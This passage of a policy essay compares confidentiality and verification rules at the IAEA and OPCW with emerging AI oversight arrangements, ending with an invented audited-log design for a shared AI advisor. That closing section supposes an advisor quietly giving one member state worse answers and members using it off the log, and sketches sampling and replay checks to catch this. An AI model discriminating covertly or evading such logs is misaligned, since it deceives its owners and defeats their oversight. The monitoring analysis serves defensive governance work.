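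Grossi's staff kept pressing for the rest, and on 29 January they warned Iran that without reports and access they could not conclude that its declared material had stayed in peaceful use. Iran refused on 2 February, adding that normal safeguards "would be inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". According to the IAEA, Iran then offered to have inspectors examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at its atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran instead of at the site. They could then have studied the drawings without visiting a possible target. Ten days after the offer, the new attacks began and the IAEA again stopped its inspections.

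Bushehr has been the exception since then, with inspections on 1–3 June and 12–15 September. Its operating reactor burns Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5 per cent, far below the near-weapons-grade uranium that worries other governments. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reports that the Board demanded wider access in June but did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council. By mid-November the demand had still not led to an inspection of any bombed plant.

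Inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month. By 13 November 2026 they had missed about 17 monthly checks in Iran. The Agency told member states that day that its inspectors could return at short notice, and it encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures", according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Iran refused to discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, but said it remained committed to meeting its obligations once conditions allowed.

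### What Iran blames on leaks and what it blames on the attacks

Iranian officials often make both complaints in the same week, but they have given different reasons for different decisions.

| Date | Iran's decision | Main reason it gave | Role of confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Suspend cooperation by law | The attacks, and the safety of plants and scientists | Background complaint |
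| August 2025 | Reject two inspectors | Design pages taken from Fordow | The whole complaint |
| November 2025 | End the Cairo agreement | The Board's resolution | Little or none |
| February 2026 | Refuse normal safeguards | Attacks and continuing threats | None in the passages the Agency quoted |
| November 2026 | Refuse talks on resuming inspections | American threats | Concern about the reward and about data reaching the United States |

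Iran based only one decision mainly on a breach of confidentiality, and the Agency lost two inspectors as a result. Iran counted 125 inspectors in the office that dealt with the country, so the Agency had many others. Almost all inspection stopped after the bombing, as Iran itself says. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, argued in November 2026 that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

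Najafi's argument explains why inspectors left in June 2025 better than it explains why they could not return. Inspectors did visit undamaged plants that autumn and winter, so access was possible when Iran wanted it. Iran can also gain from uncertainty about its 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, because an enemy cannot easily destroy a stock it cannot find, and other governments must allow for the possibility that Iran will turn it into bombs. Iran's fear of attack may be entirely sincere even if it also helps maintain that uncertainty.

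Tighter secrecy could meet some of Iran's concerns. The IAEA might tell the Board how much uranium inspectors had verified without saying where it was, although the Board would first have to drop its request for locations. The Agency could also restrict the files to a few inspectors whom Iran accepts, and monitor who opens them.

None of this would hide the visit. Satellites can follow a convoy from a Tehran hotel to a tunnel entrance, and an inspection lasting several days would suggest that the tunnel contained something worth measuring. Iran could move the uranium to a neutral building for the inspection, but it would be exposed on the road. Even if no inspector leaked anything, Iran would still need some assurance that nobody would bomb the site afterwards, which the Agency has no power to give.

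## How the chemical weapons treaty handles breaches of confidentiality

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit military sites and ordinary chemical plants. They learn trade and military secrets, as the Agency's inspectors do, but their treaty has an annex on protecting those secrets. It also has a standing commission for disputes about leaks. Korea wanted the Agency to have such a commission in 1996, and Iran requested one in 2021.

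### Who may read what

Under OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General thinks disclosure could damage that state or the working of the treaty. The policy in OPCW (2017) divides confidential information into three levels.

| Level | Likely harm from a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to the treaty or to somebody's interests | Routine correspondence, general reports on results |
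| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection plans and reports, production processes |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their analysis, site plans, customer lists |

A state chooses the confidentiality classification for the information it supplies. When OPCW staff write a document, the author proposes a classification and the Director-General decides. A state may not use classification to hide a violation.

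Other governments can see even a document classified at the highest level if the treaty entitles them to it. The OPCW must routinely give every member the other members' declarations, along with general reports on what inspections achieved. A government can therefore read what a rival has declared about its chemical plants, a right that paragraph 5 of the nuclear model agreement does not give it.

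In return, the convention requires governments that read these papers to keep them confidential and use them "exclusively" in connection with their rights and duties under the treaty. Under the policy, they are to protect OPCW information at least as well as their own comparable secrets, and the OPCW can ask how they do it.

Inspectors may request only the information they need, and may not record unrelated things they see. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up there. Inspectors should take away as little confidential information as possible, and the OPCW should store it, where practical, in a form that does not identify the plant. If sensitive information unrelated to compliance reaches OPCW headquarters by mistake, it is automatically classified as Highly Protected unless the state says otherwise.

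Each OPCW job description specifies what the employee may see. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to read confidential information about it. Employees sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the following five years. The Annex separately forbids them, with no time limit, to disclose confidential information after they leave.

A state that demands a "challenge inspection" of another may send an observer if the inspected state agrees. The rules require the observer's government to make sure it can punish the observer for a leak, with penalties comparable to those for its own officials.

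### Investigation, punishment and the commission

The Director-General must promptly investigate if there is sufficient indication of a breach or if a member state alleges one. The Director-General disciplines the staff responsible and, in serious cases, can waive their immunity. A national court with jurisdiction could then try them. Member states must help with investigations only "to the extent possible", so a reluctant government could limit its help.

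Under the chemical weapons treaty's Annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff, whereas under the nuclear rules a state can claim damages from the Agency and take the claim to arbitration. Iran would therefore have a much weaker claim for damages under the system it wants the Agency to copy.

If a breach involves both a member state and the OPCW, it goes to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality, usually called the Confidentiality Commission. The member states elected its first twenty members for two years, according to OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997). Five regional groups nominate the members, who include diplomats, technical specialists and experts in international law (OPCW, 2016). They serve in a personal capacity, though the diplomats among them presumably still want good future postings from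 their governments.

Nobody asked the commission to resolve a dispute in its first nineteen years. In May 2024 its members were still practicing, that time on a mock case for conciliation and arbitration, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024). No real case is publicly known. Confidential OPCW material has become public at least twice since 2018, so the lack of known cases does not show that the rules prevent leaks.

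### The car park in The Hague

In April 2018 four Russians parked a hired car at the Marriott hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. The boot held an antenna for equipment to intercept the OPCW's wireless network and login codes, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*. Dutch intelligence, which had been watching the men, stopped the operation on 13 April. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* attributes the operation to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The Netherlands expelled the men and, in October, made the operation public. Russia's foreign ministry called the accusations "big fantasies", DutchNews.nl (2018) reported.

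Russia had an interest in two OPCW inquiries at the time. The OPCW was checking Britain's analysis of the nerve agent that had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. According to the UK government's *Minister for Europe statement*, the OPCW was also about to investigate an alleged chemical attack by Russia's ally Syria at Douma, near Damascus.

The day after the Dutch stopped the operation, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read publicly from a confidential laboratory report for the Skripal investigation. He said the laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical that Western armies had once held, and suggested that this was the real poison. A few days later, the OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it had included to test the laboratory. These details come from Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria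 claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), which sharply criticizes people who think the Douma attack was staged.

How Lavrov got the report is unknown. The Dutch had just stopped one attempt to get into the OPCW's network, but its Director-General, Fernando Arias, has said somebody had targeted the organisation before. The report could also have come from someone with access to it.

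This was a very clear disclosure by a government, because the speaker was a foreign minister at a public event. Yet no one is known to have taken it to the commission. One reason may be that the treaty's duty covers information that a state "receives in confidence" from the OPCW, so Russia could have argued that the duty did not apply to a document obtained some other way. That defence would be odd, but it might work. A quick public correction was also more useful than a ruling months later, even though the OPCW had to reveal how it tests its laboratories.

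### The leaked documents on Douma

The OPCW's fact-finding mission reported on 1 March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that an attack with a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, took place at Douma on 7 April 2018. In May 2019 a group of academics who doubted this finding published an internal OPCW document by an inspector, Ian Henderson. He argued that two gas cylinders found at the scene had more likely been placed there by hand than dropped from the air. Placement by hand would point to rebels rather than the Syrian air force.

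Arias ordered an inquiry, appointed his deputy to lead it and hired outside investigators. They interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other electronic records. OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls Henderson "Inspector A". He had asked university professors to help him, against his team leader's instructions, and had given them a USB drive that he said held only public material. The investigators found Highly Protected documents and images on the drive. He had also shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who did not need to see it.

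"Inspector B" was Brendan Whelan, who helped draft the mission's interim report and left in August 2018. The inquiry found that he kept discussing Highly Protected information with OPCW staff after he left, including some who had no need to know it. The OPCW called both men's breaches deliberate and serious, but it did not have enough evidence to say that either had given the document to the website. According to the OPCW, both men refused to cooperate, and Henderson would not name the people who had seen his assessment.

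Someone outside the OPCW may have read the document before it appeared online. Russia wrote to the organisation on 26 April 2019, more than two weeks earlier, and its points about the cylinders were, as Al-Bab notes, remarkably similar to Henderson's. If Russia already had the document, an inquiry that could discipline only staff could not have dealt with everyone involved.

The OPCW censured Whelan and barred him from working there again. He appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies, including the Agency. He won in late 2025. Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated* reports that the tribunal found the OPCW had not properly told him the charges before punishing him. The tribunal set aside the sanction and awarded him €2,000 in costs and €20,000 of the €350,000 he had sought in damages.

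The tribunal did not decide what happened at Douma, although Whelan's supporters have presented the ruling as if it had. Its criticism of how the OPCW treated Whelan also does not invalidate the evidence from Henderson's USB drive.

The case showed that the investigation's final report left out advice from German military toxicologists, whom OPCW staff had consulted in June 2018. The toxicologists thought the victims' symptoms did not match chlorine. Maté (2026), a journalist who has long supported the dissenting inspectors, quotes a tribunal filing in which the OPCW confirms the omission and describes the advice as Highly Protected. He calls the filing an admission of a cover-up.

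The weight of the evidence still points to a chemical attack. In a later investigation, the OPCW consulted another toxicologist, who found the symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. It concluded that at least one Syrian military helicopter had dropped the cylinders and that 43 people had died, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. Independent experts reviewed the leaked papers and thought the documents did not undermine the 2019 findings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings*.

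But leaving out the toxicologists was a mistake. The OPCW could have said that some experts disagreed and explained why it was not persuaded, without naming anyone. Its own policy provides for releasing general information in a less sensitive form. Because it didn't, the disagreement came out through leaks, and people who already believed in a cover-up could cite a real omission.

Whelan (2026) says he first tried to raise the matter inside the organisation by writing to Arias in March 2019. He received no substantive answer, and in June Arias reminded him of his secrecy agreement. According to Maté, the OPCW later complained to the tribunal that Whelan's letters contained Highly Protected information. Arias was entitled to read such information, so it is hard to see how sending it to him did any harm. The Annex has detailed rules for punishing an inspector who discloses information to the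 wrong person, but it does not name anyone an inspector can go to when a report seems wrong.

The commission played no known part in any of this. Arias, who ordered the inquiry and imposed the punishment, led the organisation whose findings the two men were attacking. In April 2020 Syria, whose conduct was at issue, sent the OPCW a list of questions about the inquiry and asked it to publish them (Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW, *Note Verbal*, 2020).

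### What a commission could do for the Agency

| | The Agency | The OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Who classifies? | The Secretariat; a state can ask for a document to be safeguards confidential | The state, for what it supplies; the Director-General, for what staff write |
| Who else may read? | The Board; in practice all member states, through GovAtom | All member states, for declarations and general reports |
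| Who investigates? | The Secretariat | The Director-General, who must act if a state alleges a breach |
| Who judges? | The Director General for staff; no standing body for states | The Director-General for staff; the commission if a state and the OPCW are both involved |
| What remedy exists? | Staff discipline; claims for damage, with arbitration | Staff discipline and loss of immunity; conciliation or arbitration; no liability for breaches by staff |

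A commission would have been well suited to the 2025 dispute over the Fordow design pages. A few neutral experts could have read the pages and decided within weeks whether taking them to Vienna was a breach. Iran might have ignored an unwelcome decision, but other governments would have had a neutral judgment to rely on instead of two conflicting letters.

Such a commission could also have ruled on whether the Board may publish reports on Iran's nuclear material without Iran's consent. At present the Board decides whether to publish, so it is in effect the judge of its own powers. A ruling in 2005, when Iran first complained, could have spared both sides twenty years of argument over the question.

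If the IAEA had had a commission like the chemical treaty's, the disputes in Washington would have gone much as they did. The commission might have decided whether Roger Richter, the inspector who testified about Osirak in 1981, had broken his duty of confidentiality, though under the chemical rules even that question would normally go to the Director-General. Senators wanted to know whether Iraq could make plutonium unnoticed and, in 2015, whether the sampling at Parchin was sound, and a commission that rules on leaks does not answer such questions. It also would not have discovered that Iran had the Agency's papers in 2004, because it acts only when somebody brings a case.

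The early leaks of the quarterly reports are the hardest problem, because diplomats are the most likely sources. Adopting the duty that the chemical treaty places on governments would help the Agency more here than adopting its commission, because a commission would have little to enforce against governments without such a duty. Under a similar duty, it would be a breach for a government to pass a safeguards report to a reporter or use one to choose a bombing target.

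Even with both, someone would have to prove which government was responsible. A commission could examine GovAtom's access records more easily than a Director General who depends on the same governments for money and votes. But if it found that one diplomat had opened a report a minute before the report reached a news agency, the diplomat's government could deny everything and decline to hand over any messages. If the evidence became too embarrassing, the government could recall the diplomat and send another with the same instructions.

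## AI records that regulators and auditors can read but the public cannot

AI has no international inspectorate like the Agency, but laws in Europe and California, and contracts between AI companies and outside testers, already give a few people access to records that the public cannot see. These arrangements define fairly clearly who may read the records but are much vaguer about what those readers should tell the public.

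### The European Commission's new powers

The European Union's AI Act covers AI systems sold or used in the EU, including the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand a developer's technical documents. If these aren't enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model, appoint outside experts and ask for source code. It can also restrict sales of a model and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

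Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities, the bodies that certify some AI systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. They must protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, much like the Agency under paragraph 8 of the model safeguards agreement, and must delete the data once they no longer need them. Deletion limits the damage from a later theft, but it also prevents regulators from looking for trends over many years the way the Agency does.

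Many officials can read this material. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 74*, national authorities can examine the documents and training data of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If an authority cannot proceed because it lacks information about the general-purpose model inside such a system, the EU AI Act's *Article 75* requires the Commission's AI Office to send what it considers relevant within 30 days. The EU AI Act's *Article 77* lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents too, under the same duty of confidentiality. The Act also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, if an agreement with them guarantees adequate protection. Together, these readers could be as numerous as GovAtom's, but each needs a reason to see a particular file.

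The public may learn very little, because the Act does not require the Commission to publish a verdict on every model it evaluates. If the Commission says nothing about a model, it could have passed, still be under evaluation, or never have been evaluated. The Agency's yearly statement at least distinguishes the states that passed from those it is still evaluating.

Article 78 sets no penalty for a leak and relies on other EU and national law. The EU's treaties bind Commission officials to secrecy even after they leave, and make the EU liable for damage its staff cause in their work. An injured company could therefore sue in the EU's courts, and a national court could hear a case against a national official. The Agency cannot offer an inspected state as much legal recourse.

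A critique on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies because they can claim a trade secret with little evidence, while the Act never defines "strictly necessary", the test regulators must meet. This is a reasonable worry for a small national authority facing a large company. It is less serious for the Commission, which can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for withholding documents or access.

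### California's confidential summaries

California's *SB 53*, which became law in September 2025, addresses the risk from AI companies' internal use of their own models, which is especially hard for outsiders to see. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. The law requires large developers of frontier models to assess whether this internal use could cause a catastrophe and to send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

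Legislators had considered making these assessments public. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the switch to confidential summaries among the amendments that narrowed the bill. Another amendment cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law defines large developers as those earning more than $500 million a year, so the maximum penalty for a violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

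The office has less direct evidence than the Agency's Board, which reads reports by inspectors who have visited the plants. The office reads a company's summary of its own assessment. The law forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, but it does not provide for inspections to verify them.

California's public records law does not apply to the summaries. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, with the information combined and anonymized. The AI law covers so few companies that readers may still be able to guess who was involved, just as a reader of the Agency's 2018 report could work out Switzerland's nuclear stock. The yearly report does not cover the risk summaries, so the public gets no conclusion about internal use. The AI law's penalties apply to developers, so a leak by an official falls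 under California's general rules for public employees.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Private testers can see more than the California office does, but on terms the AI company has agreed to. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read some of the model's normally hidden reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on its own or by speeding up AI research.

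*Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* also discloses that METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. No inspected state has that power over the Agency's conclusions. OpenAI may not have changed anything important, but readers cannot check. A tester that breaks such an agreement risks a lawsuit and the loss of future access. Losing access would be a severe penalty for an organisation that exists to test models, and fear of it could make a tester too cautious in its criticism.

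Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has proposed making this kind of access a legal duty. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he complained that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and let the government block dangerous training.

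Evaluators who work in the building could examine a model before the company starts relying on it. They might also hear about a project that the company had left out of its reports. IAEA inspectors at the Karlsruhe reprocessing plant worked in much the same way.

The proposal's value would depend heavily on what evaluators could publish without the company's consent. They would also need someone outside the company to approach if it ignored a warning, an option Brendan Whelan did not have under the OPCW's rules.

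| Arrangement | Who reads | What the public learns | What happens after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, national authorities and their experts | Fines and other decisions the Commission announces | EU or national law applies; the company may sue for damages |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | From 2027, a yearly report on incidents without names | No special penalty for officials |
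| Contracts with testers | The testers | The testers' report, sometimes after the company approves it | A lawsuit or loss of access |

### Treaty proposals that borrow from the Agency

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could check each other's compliance with rules for AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely independent ways to do this while keeping the work confidential. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

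The monitoring devices could record the data that enter and leave a group of chips, or the power the chips use. The state would declare what the chips had been doing, and inspectors would pick parts of the declared work at random and run them again on equipment that both sides trust. Suppose a state divides its record of a year's computing into 10,000 pieces and falsifies 300 of them to hide a forbidden training run. If inspectors rerun 1 per cent of the pieces, their chance of choosing at least one of the false ones is:

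1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

As with containers of plutonium, the method is much weaker against a single item, because inspectors would have only a 1 per cent chance of choosing it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, a level that companies had passed years earlier. States would have to declare their AI chips and keep all but the smallest groups of them where an international body could monitor them. The body's inspectors would verify the number of chips and how they were being used.

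Chips resemble nuclear material in that they are difficult to make, few companies produce the best ones, and inspectors can count them. A trained model, however, is a file that a thief can copy without leaving a gap in the inventory, so the Agency's calculation of material unaccounted for has no equivalent for a copied model. These proposals are also designed to check the amount and type of computing, so inspectors would not normally need to read people's conversations with an AI.

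Cryptography could let inspectors check some records without reading them. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. If a company hands over each record's hash as soon as it makes the record, an inspector who later reads the record can confirm that nobody has edited it. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about a secret file is true, for example that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model. For large models, making such a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. Neither method can expose an answer that the company never recorded.

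### The enzyme that two groups found

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 depended on records that only an AI company could read. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made a discovery in viruses that infect bacteria "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

About 950 Claude agents, copies of the model that work through a task on their own, spent 21 hours searching DNA data for enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). One of the 20 had a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA beside the enzyme's gene. This layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial system that became the basis of gene editing, but nobody yet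 knows what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) recounts that the team called the enzymes "jumbotrons" after the unusually large "jumbo" viruses that contain them. The team had not published its results but had shared some of them with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre also kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account.

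He worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports that he thought it important to raise the possibility. In October he called the two results "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately, and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that human direction and earlier science played a larger part than Anthropic suggested. He also said he would stop using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article.

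Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first point does not contradict Mestre, since his work was unpublished. If true, the other two would answer his main concern, but outsiders cannot check them.

The match between the two results is less suspicious than it may seem. The agents chose their 20 systems from the 3,500 by looking for oddities, and a long row of repeats is the kind a biologist would also notice. If they had chosen at random, the chance of including any particular system would have been about 0.6 per cent. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told *The New York Times* that many researchers in the field knew about such systems.

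Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, offers some evidence for the company's side. It says that transcripts of the agents' sessions show Claude looking directly at the DNA and noticing the repeats, and it traces this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Claude could plausibly have found the system this way without help from Mestre's chats. This does not rule out that something the model had learned made it more inclined to think the repeats were important.

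### What an independent reader could have settled

Suppose Anthropic and Mestre had agreed on a reviewer who could read the records and publish only the conclusions.

| Question | Records to read | What could remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Did the biology team read Mestre's chats? | The log of who opened them | Copies or conversations outside the log |
| Did Anthropic train Claude on them? | His account settings and the training data | Reworded material |
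| How much did people guide the search? | The first instructions and the agents' sessions | Advice given before the search |
| When did Mestre's team know about the repeats? | The dated chats and the team's own files | Earlier work by other groups |

The access log would be the quickest record to check. An entry showing that a member of the biology team had opened Mestre's chats would disprove Anthropic's statement. A log with no such entry would support the statement, but only if the log recorded every way of reading the chats. Even then, an employee with legitimate access, perhaps someone investigating misuse, could have mentioned the work to a colleague.

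The log would not show whether a chat was used for training, because software does the training without anyone having to open the chat. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its terms so that it could train on chats from personal accounts whose owners allowed it. The reviewer would therefore need to know which setting Mestre had chosen, and then search the training data for his text. "Jumbotrons" would be a good search term because few other people would have used it for an enzyme. If the search found nothing, Anthropic's denial would be much more convincing, though a search for exact words could miss a paraphrase.

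The reviewer could probably settle most of the argument about human guidance. Anthropic's announcement says its scientists supplied only the first instructions and the laboratory work. The technical report says that nobody intervened during the search but that the scientists directed the later analysis. Claude would deserve much less credit if the first instructions mentioned jumbo viruses or repeats. If they only asked for unusual enzymes, Mestre's suspicion about human direction would look weaker.

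Anthropic's records might help Mestre too. His chats are dated, so with his permission the reviewer could confirm what his team told Claude about the repeats, and when. Recul points out that nobody outside can yet compare the two sides' evidence. A reviewer could compare it without publishing the dissertation or Anthropic's training data.

Some of the disagreement is over what counts as a discovery. Several biologists objected that noticing a strange pattern is the easy part, and that the discovery comes when somebody works out what the pattern does. On that view, neither group has made the discovery yet, whatever the logs contain.

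Even if the reviewer found Mestre's text in the training data, Claude might not have needed it, because any model could have noticed the repeats in the DNA data. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model it had trained without his chats. The original search took less than a day, so a rerun would be practical. If that model also picked out the repeats, the chats were probably unnecessary. A failure would be harder to interpret, since an older model might be worse at biology.

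## Testing an auditor-only log for a shared AI advisor

An independent reviewer could probably have settled much of the dispute between Anthropic and Mestre by looking for a few known facts in one company's records. Auditors of a shared AI advisor would have a harder job. They would have to look for unreported violations in questions from governments that might be rivals, and then convince the other members that they had looked properly.

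No group of states owns such an advisor yet, but joint development is a serious proposal. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could build frontier models. Uppsala University (2026) describes these countries as mid-sized economies that would pool computing power, energy, talent and data, and share the costs, access and main decisions.

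One motive is fear of losing access to other countries' AI. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a more detailed plan for AI under joint control. Nine countries would found the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to take most decisions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model and have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The AI could not be loyal to any single country or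 person. The plan has no rule on logging or publishing the AI's answers, so the design below is an invented example.

### The design

Ten member states own one advisor and together ask it a million questions a year. The log records each question, who asked it, the answer, the time and the model version. Each entry also includes the hash (a short check code) of the previous entry. Every day the operator sends the latest hash to all ten members. If someone later edits or deletes an entry, the hashes after it will no longer match the members' copies.

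A member can read its own entries and nobody else's. An independent audit staff can read them all, and once a year it publishes a statement on whether the members and the operator have kept four rules:

1. Every member has equal access to the advisor.
2. Nobody gets help with forbidden subjects, such as biological weapons.
3. Nobody uses the advisor to harm another member.
4. Nobody uses the advisor outside the log.

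Multilateral arms control agreements use independent staff less often than mutual inspection. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements among more than two states, the parties inspected each other in 53 per cent of the mechanisms, a body set up by the treaty did so in 26 per cent, and an outside body did so in 21 per cent. Mutual inspection would let the members read each other's answers, which this log is meant to prevent. With an independent staff, the members would have to agree on the auditors. Under Forethought's voting shares, the United States could appoint them alone unless the treaty made their appointment a major decision.

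Auditors can test an entry by putting the same question to the same version of the model and comparing its answer with the logged one. In their work on verifying AI agreements, Baker and colleagues conclude that reproducing an answer exactly is feasible, but the log would need more than the five items above. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the operator must record the numbers that determined those choices. Some models also process a question differently depending on which other questions arrive at the same time. With those models, auditors have to rerun the whole batch.

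Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the records adds about 0.01 per cent to the cost of producing the answers. Rerunning every answer would cost far more, because it would take roughly as much computing as the advisor used in the first place.

An advisor that searches the web or runs programs would need a fuller log. Auditors could not reproduce an answer based on a web page that had since changed, so the operator would have to save a copy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes verifying AI systems that use outside tools as an underexplored problem.

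### How closely it resembles nuclear safeguards

Most parts of the design have a nuclear counterpart, though some of the matches are loose.

| Nuclear safeguards | Shared advisor | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected state and plant operator | Member that asks and organisation that runs the advisor | All the members own the "plant" |
| Ledger of nuclear material | Log of questions and answers | Auditors can add up kilograms but not answers |
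| Measuring a container | Replaying a question | A replay can match exactly |
| Significant quantity | One answer that breaks a rule | There is no minimum amount |
| Seals and cameras | Hashes and monitors on the computers | A hash protects an answer only once it is in the log |
| Managed access | Hiding part of an answer from an auditor | The hidden part may be the violation |
| Undeclared plant | Unlogged question or copied model | A copy leaves no gap in the inventory |
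| Board of Governors | Council of the ten members | Every member has a seat |
| Safeguards Statement | Yearly public statement | It covers only ten states |

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared 24 of the Agency's tools with possible equivalents for AI. Krawec thought detailed inventories of AI hardware were a sound idea but hard to introduce soon, because no international body can demand them. The members of a shared advisor could solve this when they set it up, by giving their auditors the power to demand an inventory of the advisor's computers. Krawec also suggested that AI developers might cooperate more readily if their inventories stayed confidential. The Agency offers states the same confidentiality in return for their cooperation.

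Baker and colleagues based their framework on the Agency's distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. The log is correct if each entry accurately records what the advisor was asked and what it answered, and complete if it includes every use of the advisor. The yearly statement should report on correctness and completeness separately, as the Agency's does. In most years the auditors might be able to say only that the logged answers complied with the rules.

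### What auditors could learn by reading

Reading the log is most useful for finding forbidden subjects. An auditor who sees instructions for making a nerve agent does not need to know much about the person who asked for them. But a member could divide a forbidden project into fifty ordinary chemistry questions, and an auditor would have to read them together to notice the project.

It is harder to tell whether a member is planning harm. Suppose a government asks how an attacker might disable a certain type of transformer. It may want to protect its own power grid, or it may want to attack a neighbour that uses the same transformers. The advisor's answer would be the same either way. Auditors could ask the government why it wanted to know and look at what it asked next, but often they still couldn't confirm a suspicion.

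For equal access, the log shows how long each member waited, how often the advisor refused, and whether some members got an older model. It would not make a subtler kind of discrimination obvious. An advisor that gave one country slightly worse engineering advice might produce answers that all looked competent. Auditors could test for this by sending the same question under two members' names. If the advisor gave the disfavoured country a worse answer 2 per cent of the time, the chance of getting at least one worse answer in 150 tests would be:

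1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

The auditors would still have to recognise that an answer was worse, and the test would fail if the advisor discriminated only on the most important questions. Removing the member's name before the question reached the advisor would help, much as the Agency hides the origin of its swipe samples, but the language or subject would often reveal the country.

An auditor cannot tell from the log whether somebody used the advisor without logging it. Finding out requires checks on the computers and the people who run them.

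### Sampling a million answers

Auditors might hope to read only a sample of the answers, as inspectors measure only some of the containers in a plutonium store. By the same formula, if d of the million answers break a rule and the auditors accept a 10 per cent chance of missing all of them, they must read:

n ≈ 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/d))

| Answers that break a rule | Answers to read |
|---|---|
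| 1,000 | 2,300 |
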